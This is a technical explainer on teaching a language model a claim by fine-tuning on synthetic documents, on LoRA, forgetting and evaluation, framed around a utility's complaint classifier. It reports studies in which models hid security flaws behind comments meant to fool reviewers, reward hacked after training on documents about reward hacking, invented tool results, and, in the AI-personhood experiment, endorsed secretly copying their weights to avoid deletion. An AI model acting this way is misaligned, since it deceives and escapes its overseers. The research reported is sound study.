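Training a model to believe a false claim takes a lot of text, because the training has to override what the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in the least plausible claims kept rising with more. The full set of 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with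 GPT-4.1 Nano. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 to 80,000 documents per claim, usually 40,000, and belief rose with the number of documents in every model they tried. By comparison, the utility's 240 labelled complaints, at about 20 tokens each, total less than 5,000 tokens.

Training on fewer but longer documents also gave good results with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. These runs used about 9,600 documents of some 2,100 tokens each (20.5 million tokens in total), LoRA at rank 32, batches of eight documents and a learning rate (the size of each training step) that peaked at 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. With the total number of training tokens fixed, three passes through a third of the generated text (about 7 million tokens) often changed behaviour more than one pass through all of it.

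Repeating documents can't always make up for having fewer different ones, however. Slocum and colleagues also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. This didn't weaken belief in plausible claims. But belief in one claim, that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a certain kind of comment, fell from 80% to 50% with 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. Very small adapters need more passes over the data. LoRA at rank 1 did much worse than rank 64 after one pass but recovered after ten.

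Training a finished chat model on plain documents can damage its writing. In the gpt-oss runs, between 2% and 10% of the larger model's answers became garbled. These answers usually began normally but didn't stop where they should have, and continued into random tokens or something like a web page. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had almost no such errors. A classifier that compares only the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine" doesn't generate the text where the garbling appears, so the utility could miss the damage unless it also had the model write a few ordinary answers.

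### Tests of belief

A model that repeats the rule when asked about it has passed only the easiest test. The table adapts the main tests from Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues to the discolouration rule.

| Test | Example for the utility |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Does this utility treat brown tap water as urgent or routine? |
| Open question | What happens after a customer reports brown water? |
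| Comparison | Here are two accounts of the utility's policy. Which is more likely to be true? |
| Related task | Write the menu for the utility's telephone line. |
| Consequence | Which crews does the utility need at weekends? |
| Rough estimate | How many same-day visits does it make in a month? |
| Warning | The same open question, after a notice that the model has just learned something false. |
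| Debate | A second model argues against the rule for four turns. |

Slocum and colleagues used tests like these on 24 false claims, most of them implanted in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one claim per copy. The claims ranged from invented news the model could not check to plain falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One claim set the usual temperature for baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, they asked it for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs.

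They compared training with putting the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts per claim and used the best. On tasks, consequences and estimates, both methods worked well for all but the least plausible claims. But when a notice told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, the trained models changed their answers only slightly, while the prompted ones often returned to the true answer. In debates, the trained models mostly held their position and often argued using details from the invented setting.

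Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues had a trained Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced belief. They suggest that current training does little to encourage models to question their existing beliefs, so a future model might do better.

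These scores leave out every answer that didn't clearly favour either version, so a model with a belief rate of 90% can still have given many evasive answers. Classification avoids this problem because each answer must be either "urgent" or "routine".

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would be implanted successfully by measuring the probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. The discolouration rule should be easy to implant by this standard, because the model has no information about this one company's policy and so no earlier belief to overcome.

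That also weakens the case for training. Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt worked at least as well as synthetic documents for plausible claims, and less well only for implausible ones. Resisting pressure is somewhat useful for a classifier, because a customer might write "Your website says brown water is harmless", but a sentence in the prompt can deal with that case too.

### Recalling a claim and acting on it

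A model trained on documents that contain a claim can apply the claim in one task but not in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing gravity as an inverse cube law, and the model then used this false law to solve physics problems. When they showed it descriptions of the false law and the real inverse square law and asked which was true, it chose the real one.

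In another experiment, they taught a model the claim about comments that make reviewers ignore code, then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model almost always recognised the claim as false in the comparison test, but it still sometimes wrote such comments above its code, as though they would hide the flaws.

The opposite failure matters more to the utility. In the gpt-oss runs, models often answered direct questions about a claim correctly but ignored it when a task called for it. A small calculation shows how this could mislead someone who tests only recall. Suppose the model gives the weak-tea complaint a probability of 0.95 for "urgent" whenever it connects the complaint with the rule and 0.10 when it doesn't. If it makes the connection with probability *q*, then on average

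p(urgent) = 0.95*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*).

| *q* | p(urgent) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | routine |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | urgent |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | urgent |

All three models might answer "Is brown water urgent?" correctly every time, because the question already links brown water to urgency. The calculation shows why the utility has to test the labels the models give to complaints, although a single forward pass doesn't literally select one of two states. The test complaints should avoid the documents' wording, for example by describing beige laundry or water that looks strange in the cup before the tea bag goes in.

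The model is more likely to make the connection if the documents resemble the task. For the utility, this means fewer newspaper profiles and more handbook pages about sorting written complaints. In the gpt-oss runs, the most effective remedy was to put the test prompts in front of the training documents. But this made some models' ordinary answers read like web pages and badly damaged those models as chat assistants, so the team largely stopped doing it. If the utility tries this, it should use only the general instructions from its classification prompt and leave out the held-back complaints.

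Documents can also describe what the model itself does. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). None of the texts demonstrated the behaviour, yet training on them could increase or decrease it. For the utility, such a document would describe complaint-sorting software that marks brown water as urgent. The model would have less to infer from it than from a document about repair crews.

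Making a claim easier to recall can also make a model bring it up where it isn't relevant. When trained without the marker and the web pages, the models of Slocum and colleagues sometimes mentioned the implanted claim in answers to distantly related questions. A model trained on false trial results for a drug brought up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The gpt-oss runs left out the marker, and some also left out the web pages, so that the model would recall the claim more often. The utility needs a level of recall between these two, since a model that recalls the rule too readily might call a complaint urgent because a customer spilled coffee on a bill and turned it brown. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that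 reveal the subject of the training, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

### Neighbouring beliefs

If the model learns to treat discoloured water as urgent, it might also start to treat a strange taste or low pressure as urgent. Whether that is welcome depends on the rule. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measures this kind of spread for three false claims, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and training sets of 40,000 to 80,000 documents.

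The measurements come from a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's activations that estimates how strongly the model represents a statement as true. Each claim had 20 statements that it made more likely and 20 negations of such statements. For example, if scientists had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows the average probability before training and the change afterwards.

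| False claim | Statements | 3B: before, change | 8B: before, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | The claim | 0.27, +0.53 | 0.09, +0.38 |
| | Consequences | 0.48, +0.27 | 0.47, −0.02 |
| | Negated consequences | 0.40, −0.06 | 0.40, −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | The claim | 0.94, +0.05 | 0.85, +0.09 |
| | Consequences | 0.82, +0.05 | 0.68, −0.06 |
| | Negated consequences | 0.38, 0 | 0.29, −0.03 |
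| Mathematics depends on location | The claim | 0.68, +0.21 | 0.40, +0.54 |
| | Consequences | 0.64, +0.10 | 0.44, +0.16 |
| | Negated consequences | 0.59, −0.22 | 0.54, −0.26 |

The claim itself became more probable every time. In the smaller model, its consequences also became more probable, but the probabilities of unrelated control statements changed too. In the larger model, the consequences became more probable only for the claim about mathematics, and the control statements changed less. The larger model therefore seems to have learned the claims more narrowly, although two models from one family are weak evidence.

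The probe is also a doubtful measure of belief. It gave the invented dwarf planet a probability of 0.94 before the smaller model had trained on any document about it. In the same model, the probabilities of the consequences and their negations averaged 0.82 and 0.38, which add up to 1.20 instead of 1. The small changes in the table are probably meaningless, but the large ones for cakes and mathematics are harder to dismiss.

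In the same experiments, training on false claims made true and false statements harder to tell apart in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average probabilities of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods was 0.88 before training. It fell to 0.78 after training on the documents about cakes, 0.73 after those about the planet and 0.67 after those about mathematics. These results don't establish whether the false content caused the drop. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on correct maths problems also lowered it, to 0.75. The three sets of false documents also differed in size, and the largest set produced the largest drop. Separating the effect of false content from that of the format would require a set of true synthetic documents of the same length and style.

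The effects of training on opinions spread in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but that the training still changed their results on a separate test of gender bias. Training may therefore affect a practical task even if it seems unrelated to the training topics.

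This is a reason for the utility to make the claim about its own policy rather than about water. Documents in which discoloured water is always dangerous would teach the model a falsehood with many consequences, which it might repeat to customers. A policy has fewer consequences, and these, such as same-day visits, would be true if the rule were real. To check for spread, the utility could take 20 complaints about taste, smell and pressure that its staff consider routine and compare the model's log-odds on them before and after training.

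### A model taught that some AI systems are moral persons

Even when a model passes most tests of whether it believes a claim, the claim may affect its behaviour only in some situations. In one recent experiment, a researcher wrote a description of the year 2027 in which a respected group of universities concludes that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons, whose interests count in their own right. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B for three passes on 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each. The model then scored highly on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including the warning and debate tests.

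The first test of behaviour had 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen money from its user and claimed the money as wages. The original model almost never sided with the AI, but the trained model did so in 38% of its answers. Putting the description in the original model's prompt had a much larger effect than the training did. One possible reason is that the trained model had to connect the questions with what it had learned, and most of the questions didn't mention the year or the type of AI system in the documents.

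Next, another language model played out seven longer scenarios with the trained model, five times each. The largest change came in a conversation about the welfare of AI systems. The trained model argued that the invented research group existed, called itself a moral person, and in one run approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. The documents had described 11 specific systems as moral persons, and Qwen3-32B wasn't one of them, so the model had applied the claim too widely.

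The trained model behaved much like the original in five workplace scenarios, including an order to delete an AI system that wanted to continue existing and a choice between giving resources to a person or to an AI. It behaved worse in the remaining scenario, mostly because it invented the results of software tools, which has little to do with moral status. Each scenario had only five runs, and some runs of the original model failed, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

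The scenarios that changed least also gave the model the fewest reminders of the documents. The utility's model could show the same pattern on a smaller scale, applying the discolouration rule to "brown water" but not to beige laundry. It could also show the overextension, applying the rule to brown puddles in the street. Ordinary held-back complaints may include neither kind of case, so the utility would have to write test complaints for both.

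### Claims supplied in the prompt

Every new claim normally requires its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked slot in its system prompt. They had a generator write about 10,000 false claims and, for most of their experiments, kept 200 to 500 documents for each. During training, each document followed a prompt with that document's claim in the slot, and the loss covered only the document. Afterwards, they put a new claim in the slot and used the model for ordinary conversation.

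The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions about claims that weren't in the training data, it was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. In a separate test with only 40 training claims, increasing the documents per claim from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The model evidently learns the general habit better from a varied set of claims than from more text about the same few.

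The resulting belief was weaker than the one produced by training on 10,000 documents about a single claim. The two methods gave similar results on consequences and rough estimates for most kinds of claim. But the model with the claim in its prompt backed down more often when a user objected twice and cited reliable sources. It also tended to mention the prompt as its source during tasks. However, it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, which training on a single claim had damaged.

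Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers. They rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning where it came from. The belief rate rose, but the rise is hard to interpret because the reward was very close to the measure of belief. The model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt. The held-out claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and results were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

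The utility doesn't need to hide the source of the discolouration rule when sorting complaints. Its model can attribute the rule to the prompt, as long as the label is right. Sutradhar and Roger found that the special slot didn't clearly beat an ordinary system prompt at influencing a model's behaviour in simulated workplace dilemmas. An ordinary prompt also lets the utility change the rule later by editing one sentence, whereas changing it in a model trained on 40,000 documents would require new documents.

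## Training on a small set without damaging the rest of the model

The utility now has 240 labelled complaints. Training on so few texts can cause overfitting, where the model learns those particular texts instead of the difference between urgent and routine complaints. It can also cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at things it could do before, because every training step changes weights it also uses for other tasks. Both problems tend to get worse with larger steps and with more steps.

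The table gives a starting point for each choice. These are judgements based on the evidence below, and nobody seems to have tested this exact combination.

| Choice | Starting point for 240 texts | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to train | LoRA on all layers, rank 8, α = 32 | Too few: training loss stays high at every learning rate |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴, falling towards zero by the end | Too high: the loss jumps, or every complaint gets the same label. Too low: the log-odds hardly move |
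| Passes through the data | At most five, saving a copy after each | Too many: loss rises on seeds left out of training |
| Stopping point | The earliest copy with close to the lowest loss on left-out seeds | Results are much worse on new complaints than on rewrites |
| Other data | One ordinary prompt per complaint, answered by the original model | Too little: ordinary answers get worse. Too much: complaints keep their old labels |

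### Full fine-tuning, LoRA or a smaller adapter

Full fine-tuning usually fits the data slightly better than LoRA. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge compared the two in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), using four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten, with 5,000 examples per task. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss (measured on texts kept out of training) in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA also did at least as well on the customers' own quality scores.

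The strongest argument for full fine-tuning comes from long conversations. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained models to follow procedures with many steps, and models trained with LoRA behaved worse than those trained with full fine-tuning, even though their held-out loss was lower (0.81 compared with 0.89). The LoRA models had trouble late in the conversation, where they had to keep track of what had already happened, which isn't necessary for sorting a 20-token complaint.

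Studies disagree on whether LoRA prevents forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.509 on a measure of retained ability with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning, but models trained on maths scored almost the same with both methods (0.567 and 0.559). O'Neill and colleagues found that both methods damaged a model's ability to follow instructions about equally. Their LoRA runs used a learning rate about 33 times as high as their full fine-tuning runs, which may explain the disagreement. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with LoRA forget less when both methods fit the task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates.

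An adapter can also be far smaller than LoRA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer, which the model adds to its hidden state at every token. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this "shift adapter" has about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, some of them text classification, average accuracy was 62.0% before training, 74.6% with the shift adapter, 74.5% with LoRA and 71.8% with full fine-tuning. Changing LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 moved accuracy by 0.3 points.

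These results suggest that much of fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has, but they don't show that the shift adapter is the best choice for the utility. Its best learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks, compared with 50 for LoRA, and the utility has few labelled complaints to use for finding the right one. The shift adapter didn't clearly need less data either. With eight examples of a writing style, it achieved 59% of the gain it made with 80, while LoRA achieved 71% of its own.

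A low rank doesn't prevent memorisation. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), which fine-tunes Qwen3-32B as a tutor, tried ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16. At every rank the training loss ended near 0.003, so the model gave a typical token of its training answers a probability of about 99.7%. The loss also ended below 0.02 for rank-8 adapters trained for three passes on 52 to 300 examples. The comparison of ranks kept α fixed at 32, so going from rank 16 to rank 1 also raised LoRA's multiplier α/*r* from 2 to 32, which changes the size of the updates.

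### The learning rate

O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³ for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. At 3 × 10⁻³, training often became unstable, and 38 runs ended no better than the original model. At 10⁻³, gradually reducing the rate during training helped.

Those runs made one pass through 5,000 examples, while the utility will make several passes through 240. A learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is already high enough to memorise a set that small, as the tutoring adapters show, so there is little reason to start higher. The gpt-oss runs on synthetic documents used an even lower rate. If the log-odds hardly move after two passes, the utility can triple the rate.

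### Passes, and what the training loss hides

With ten rewrites per seed, the model trains on each seed's content ten times in one pass and 100 times in ten passes, but the seeds contain only 24 human judgements. A training loss near zero shows that the model can reproduce these judgements, but the loss would look the same whether it had learned the utility's rule, the tone of the complaints or each complaint separately.

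In a typical example, *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) trained a LoRA adapter with 11.5 million weights on a few hundred competition maths problems.

| Training steps | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not given | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

When a model is trained on fewer examples, its validation loss starts rising sooner. *MarineSparkLM-4B* (2026) first trained an engineering model on 114 handwritten questions and answers. The training loss fell from 3.70 to 0.02 within 100 steps, but the validation loss was lowest at step 25, at 2.45, and rose to 3.89 over the remaining four fifths of the run. After the developers added 2,181 pairs written by the base model, the best checkpoint came at step 150, with a validation loss of 1.853. The two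 validation losses may not be comparable, since a model's own writing is easier for it to predict.

For the same amount of training, using more examples is better than making more passes. O'Neill and colleagues compared one pass through 10,000 examples with two passes through 5,000, and made similar comparisons at other sizes. The larger set gave a lower validation loss every time, by 16% on average. New rewrites of the same 24 seeds are only partly new data, because they add no human judgements.

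### Using left-out seeds to decide when to stop

Holding out 24 of the 240 rewrites at random and stopping when the loss on them starts to rise is an unreliable way to decide when to end training. For each held-out rewrite, on average about eight of the nine other rewrites of the same seed remain in the training set, so after ten passes the model has seen that seed's content about 80 times. The loss on the held-out rewrite can keep falling long after the model has stopped improving on new complaints.

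The stopping rule must therefore use original complaints that the utility keeps out of training, along with all their rewrites. The 20 complaints reserved for the final test can't be used for this, but the utility can divide the 24 training seeds into six groups of four, with two seeds from each class. It trains six times, leaving out one group and its 40 rewrites each time, and records the loss on the four left-out originals after every pass. It then averages the losses across the six runs, so that all 24 seeds are counted, and trains on the full training set for the number of passes that gave the lowest average loss.

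Relying on the loss curve can mean stopping earlier than necessary, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose the model classifies 17 of 20 new complaints correctly, with log-odds of 2 in favour of the right label, and three incorrectly, with log-odds of 1 in favour of the wrong one. Its average loss is 0.30. If further training triples all the log-odds, every label stays the same, but the loss rises to 0.46. The model's probabilities are then less trustworthy, which matters if staff review only the complaints it classifies with low confidence.

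When Gröger and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to talk like a pirate with LoRA, a rising held-out loss did not ruin the behaviour. For such styles they normally used 80 instructions and 250 steps of four examples, or about 12 passes. LoRA's training loss fell almost to zero while its held-out loss began to rise. The shift adapter's held-out loss fell slowly and then stayed flat. Although the shift adapter looked better on held-out loss, LoRA's answers to new instructions were slightly closer to the target style. Word overlap rose by 0.08 over the original model with LoRA and by 0.05 with the shift adapter. Both gains are small and come from one model and one style, so they are weak evidence that LoRA is better.

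O'Neill and colleagues found the same thing at a larger scale. Validation loss was lowest after about two passes and rose until the eighth, while the quality scores stayed level or improved, though they had built their training data to do well on those scores. Among runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, lower validation loss went with higher quality, so the utility can use validation loss to choose a learning rate. To choose the number of passes, it should also check the labels of the left-out seeds and, when two copies are about equally good, take the earlier one.

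### Fewer steps, replay and penalties

The earlier copy has probably also forgotten less. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning scored 0.78 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. After full fine-tuning on customer support, a Qwen3 model of this size scored 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. The learning rate also mattered. In a single eight-pass test on the same task, the score was 0.39 when the rate fell during training and 0.15 when it stayed constant.

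Another remedy is replay, which mixes ordinary data into the training set so that the model continues to train on other tasks. The utility could add 240 everyday questions and requests, with answers generated by the model before fine-tuning, so it wouldn't need the developer's original training data.

A third remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions move away from the original ones. Let *p*₀ be the original model's probabilities and *p* the current ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

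KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*₀(*y*) ln( *p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*) ),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *y*. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Training then minimizes

loss on complaints + β × average KL on ordinary prompts,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With LoRA this needs no second copy of the model, since switching off the adapter gives *p*₀.

The effect of the penalty depends heavily on which prompts it is applied to. Suppose the original model gives a billing query a probability of 0.02 for "urgent". If training moves this to 0.05, the KL divergence is only 0.01, but if it moves it to 0.50, the divergence is 0.60, so the penalty discourages the large, unwanted change. If training moves the complaint about the leak by the fuse box from 0.40 to 0.95, as the utility wants, the divergence is 1.14. Applying the penalty to the complaints themselves would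 therefore work against the training.

Replay and the KL penalty are more alike than they seem. If the replayed answers are random samples from the original model, their average loss is

H(*p*₀) + KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*),

where H(*p*₀) is the entropy of the original model's answers and doesn't depend on the training. On average, replaying such answers has the same effect as the penalty. It has almost no effect at the start, when the two models agree, and pulls harder the further the model drifts.

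There is little evidence that either remedy works on datasets this small. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) proposes mixing a share of ordinary examples with the target ones, but reports no results for this part of its recipe. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested penalizing changes to the LoRA weights according to how much those weights matter for samples of other data. This preserved about four percentage points more of the model's earlier performance than ordinary LoRA, and broader samples worked better. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model also learned less or learned more slowly. Neither remedy should be expected to correct a wrong rule, since general instruction data didn't do so in the bird-name experiment.

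### Text the model wrote itself

Several studies claim that a model forgets less when it trains on its own writing than on text from people or other models. The usual explanation involves perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token) ),

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Because of the slope of the loss, a token with a probability of 0.95 barely changes the model, while one with a probability of 0.05 pushes 19 times as hard. Human text contains more such unlikely tokens, many of which reflect only the writer's style.

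Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested this with programming and maths problems. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on human answers, on the model's own rephrasing of those answers, or on answers the model had written from scratch, keeping only correct ones. For Llama 3 8B, average perplexity on the programming problems was 4.83 for the human answers, 1.69 for the rephrased ones and 1.16 for the model's own. In a fourth version, they used the human answers but excluded tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss, which left out between a fifth and a quarter of all tokens.

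Each cell shows the average change on other tasks, followed by the change on the trained task, both as percentages of the original score.

| Model and task | Human answers | Rephrased by the model | Written by the model | Human answers, unlikely tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7; −2.2 | −5.3; −9.6 | +3.1; +1.6 | −0.2; +3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | −14.1; −17.8 | −1.1; +4.8 | +0.3; +9.6 | −0.3; +6.4 |
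| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2; −21.8 | −3.2; −4.7 | −8.1; +5.7 | +0.4; 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | −36.7; −22.8 | −14.1; −28.8 | −1.7; +9.1 | −2.9; +7.8 |

Human answers did the most damage in all four cases. They also made the models worse at the task being trained, which suggests that the learning rate was too high. When Wu and colleagues lowered Llama's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, the loss on other tasks fell from 34.7% to 1.6%, and programming improved by 1.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from combining human text with the higher learning rate.

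Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit of familiar text to smaller changes in the weights. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the size of the change was 17.75 with human answers and 6.53 with the model's own. The Gemma results fit less well. Human and rephrased programming answers changed Gemma's weights by almost the same amount (5.69 and 5.78), but its performance on other tasks fell by 38.2% with the human answers and 3.2% with the rephrased ones. The direction of the change must therefore matter as well as its size.

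The small gains in the table are also uncertain. In a comparison with a KL penalty, Wu and colleagues reported a weight change of 0 but still measured a 2.24% improvement in programming. A model whose weights hardly changed can't have learned much, so differences of two or three percent may be noise.

Training on text from other models also seems to damage a model more when the text is less familiar to it. Wu and colleagues tested answers from several generators and found more forgetting when the answers had higher perplexity under the model being trained. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process both images and text. Training on a model's own reasoning interfered less with its earlier knowledge than training on GPT-4o's reasoning.

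### What a model fails to learn from its own text

Training a model on its own writing does little damage because that writing contains little that would change the model. Self-distillation tries to get around this limit by putting the correct answer in the model's prompt. In the version called SDFT, a "student" copy of the model answers a question without help, and a "teacher" copy that has seen the correct answer supplies the probabilities the student should have given each token. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks, including using software tools. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after SDFT.

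| Model | Accuracy on tool use | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.0; 60.8; 55.7 | 64.4; 59.7; 61.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.1; 62.9; 60.8 | 62.0; 57.0; 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6; 66.0; 35.1 | 66.0; 64.0; 66.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.7; 62.9; 63.9 | 63.6; 60.8; 59.1 |

SDFT preserved more of the general abilities than ordinary fine-tuning did in three of the four models, but the larger Qwen3 model lost more of them. Llama kept its general abilities but got much worse at the new task. Averaged over all four tasks, every model learned less with SDFT.

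Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that trains on the given answers but uses the teacher's probabilities as targets, so training doesn't treat every alternative word as wrong. This gave the best average accuracy on new tasks for all four models. After training on tool use, however, it improved retention over ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point.

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 self-distillation experiments and similarly found that the model learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks, while most self-distillation settings caused less forgetting for the amount learned. When a task contradicted the model's habits, for instance by requiring arithmetic in base nine without saying so, the model learned much more from answers written by the teacher than from answers it wrote unaided. Training the model to treat brown tap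 water as urgent, as a utility might want, also contradicts its habits.

It may also matter when the model writes the text. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model learned less and forgot more when it was fine-tuned on successful answers the teacher had written in advance than when it was corrected on answers it wrote during training. A stored set of self-written texts therefore doesn't guarantee the benefit.

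For labelled complaints, whether the model wrote the rewrites makes little difference to forgetting, because the loss covers only the label. When the model predicts a different label, the surprising token is the training label itself. A single token with a perplexity above 2.5 has a probability below 0.4, so leaving such tokens out would exclude nearly every complaint the model gets wrong, and it would train mainly on complaints it already classifies correctly.

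Synthetic documents differ in that the loss covers every token. If the utility trains a model on documents about brown water, having that same model write them could avoid many updates that only teach it another model's style. It would still assign low probability to the sentences that state the rule, and those are the ones it has to learn.

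## Measuring whether the classifications changed

The utility has trained its model and now wants to know whether the model classifies complaints differently and whether the 240 training texts are the reason. It held back 20 complaints to test this. Suppose 10 are urgent and 10 are routine.

### Accuracy, label shares and log-odds

One can measure a change in classification in three ways. The change in accuracy is the share of complaints the model gets right after training minus the share it got right before. The change in the share labelled "urgent" needs no correct labels, so the utility can measure it on thousands of unlabelled complaints. The mean change in label log-odds is

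(1/*n*) Σ (*L*₁ᵢ − *L*₀ᵢ),

where *L*₀ᵢ and *L*₁ᵢ are the log-odds for complaint *i* before and after training, and *n* is the number of complaints.

Five urgent complaints show how these measures can disagree:

| p(urgent) before | p(urgent) after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Label before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −2.94 | −1.39 | routine |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | −2.20 | −0.62 | routine |
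| 0.15 | 0.45 | −1.73 | −0.20 | routine |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 2.44 | urgent |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.20 | 3.89 | urgent |

Accuracy is 40% both times, and so is the share labelled "urgent". But the log-odds of "urgent" rose by 1.59 on average, which makes the odds about five times as high. A little more training, or a few more seeds, would probably change the third complaint's label.

A rise like this doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule, because it may just have become more likely to answer "urgent" to any complaint. The utility should therefore average the scores of urgent and routine complaints separately. If both averages rise by 1.6, the model separates the two groups no better than before, and lowering the threshold for "urgent" would have had the same effect. If the urgent average rises by 1.6 and the routine average falls by 0.4, the gap between them widens by 2.0.

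Averages of log-odds can also mislead when a few values are extreme. If a complaint goes from −8 to −5, the model still gives "urgent" a probability below 1%, but the change adds as much to the average as a change from −1.5 to +1.5 would. Accuracy is the measure that matters for sorting complaints, and the log-odds are mainly useful for checking whether training is having any effect.

One can compute these numbers directly from the model's scores instead of having it answer many times. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) does this with questionnaires for depression and paranoia, using a softmax to turn the scores of only the permitted answers into probabilities. This removes the randomness of sampling, but it can hide the fact that a model no longer answers the question. If a model gives "urgent" a probability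 of 0.003, "routine" 0.001 and everything else 0.996, the method gives 75% for "urgent". The utility should check that the two labels together still get most of the probability.

The share of complaints a model labels "urgent" depends partly on how many of them are urgent. A model that catches 90% of urgent complaints and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones labels half of the held-back set "urgent", since half of that set is urgent. If only one real complaint in 50 is urgent, the same model flags about 12% of real complaints, and about one in six of those flags is correct.

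### What to compare the trained model with

A score means little without a comparison. If the trained model does better in one of the comparisons in the table, that result rules out one alternative explanation for its score.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model before training, with the same prompt | The model already gave these labels |
| The untrained model with the seeds and the written rule in its prompt | The seeds would have helped as much without training |
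| A copy trained on the 24 seeds alone, for as many steps | The rewrites added nothing to the seeds |
| A copy trained for as many steps on neutral rewrites | Any training of this length and format would have done it |

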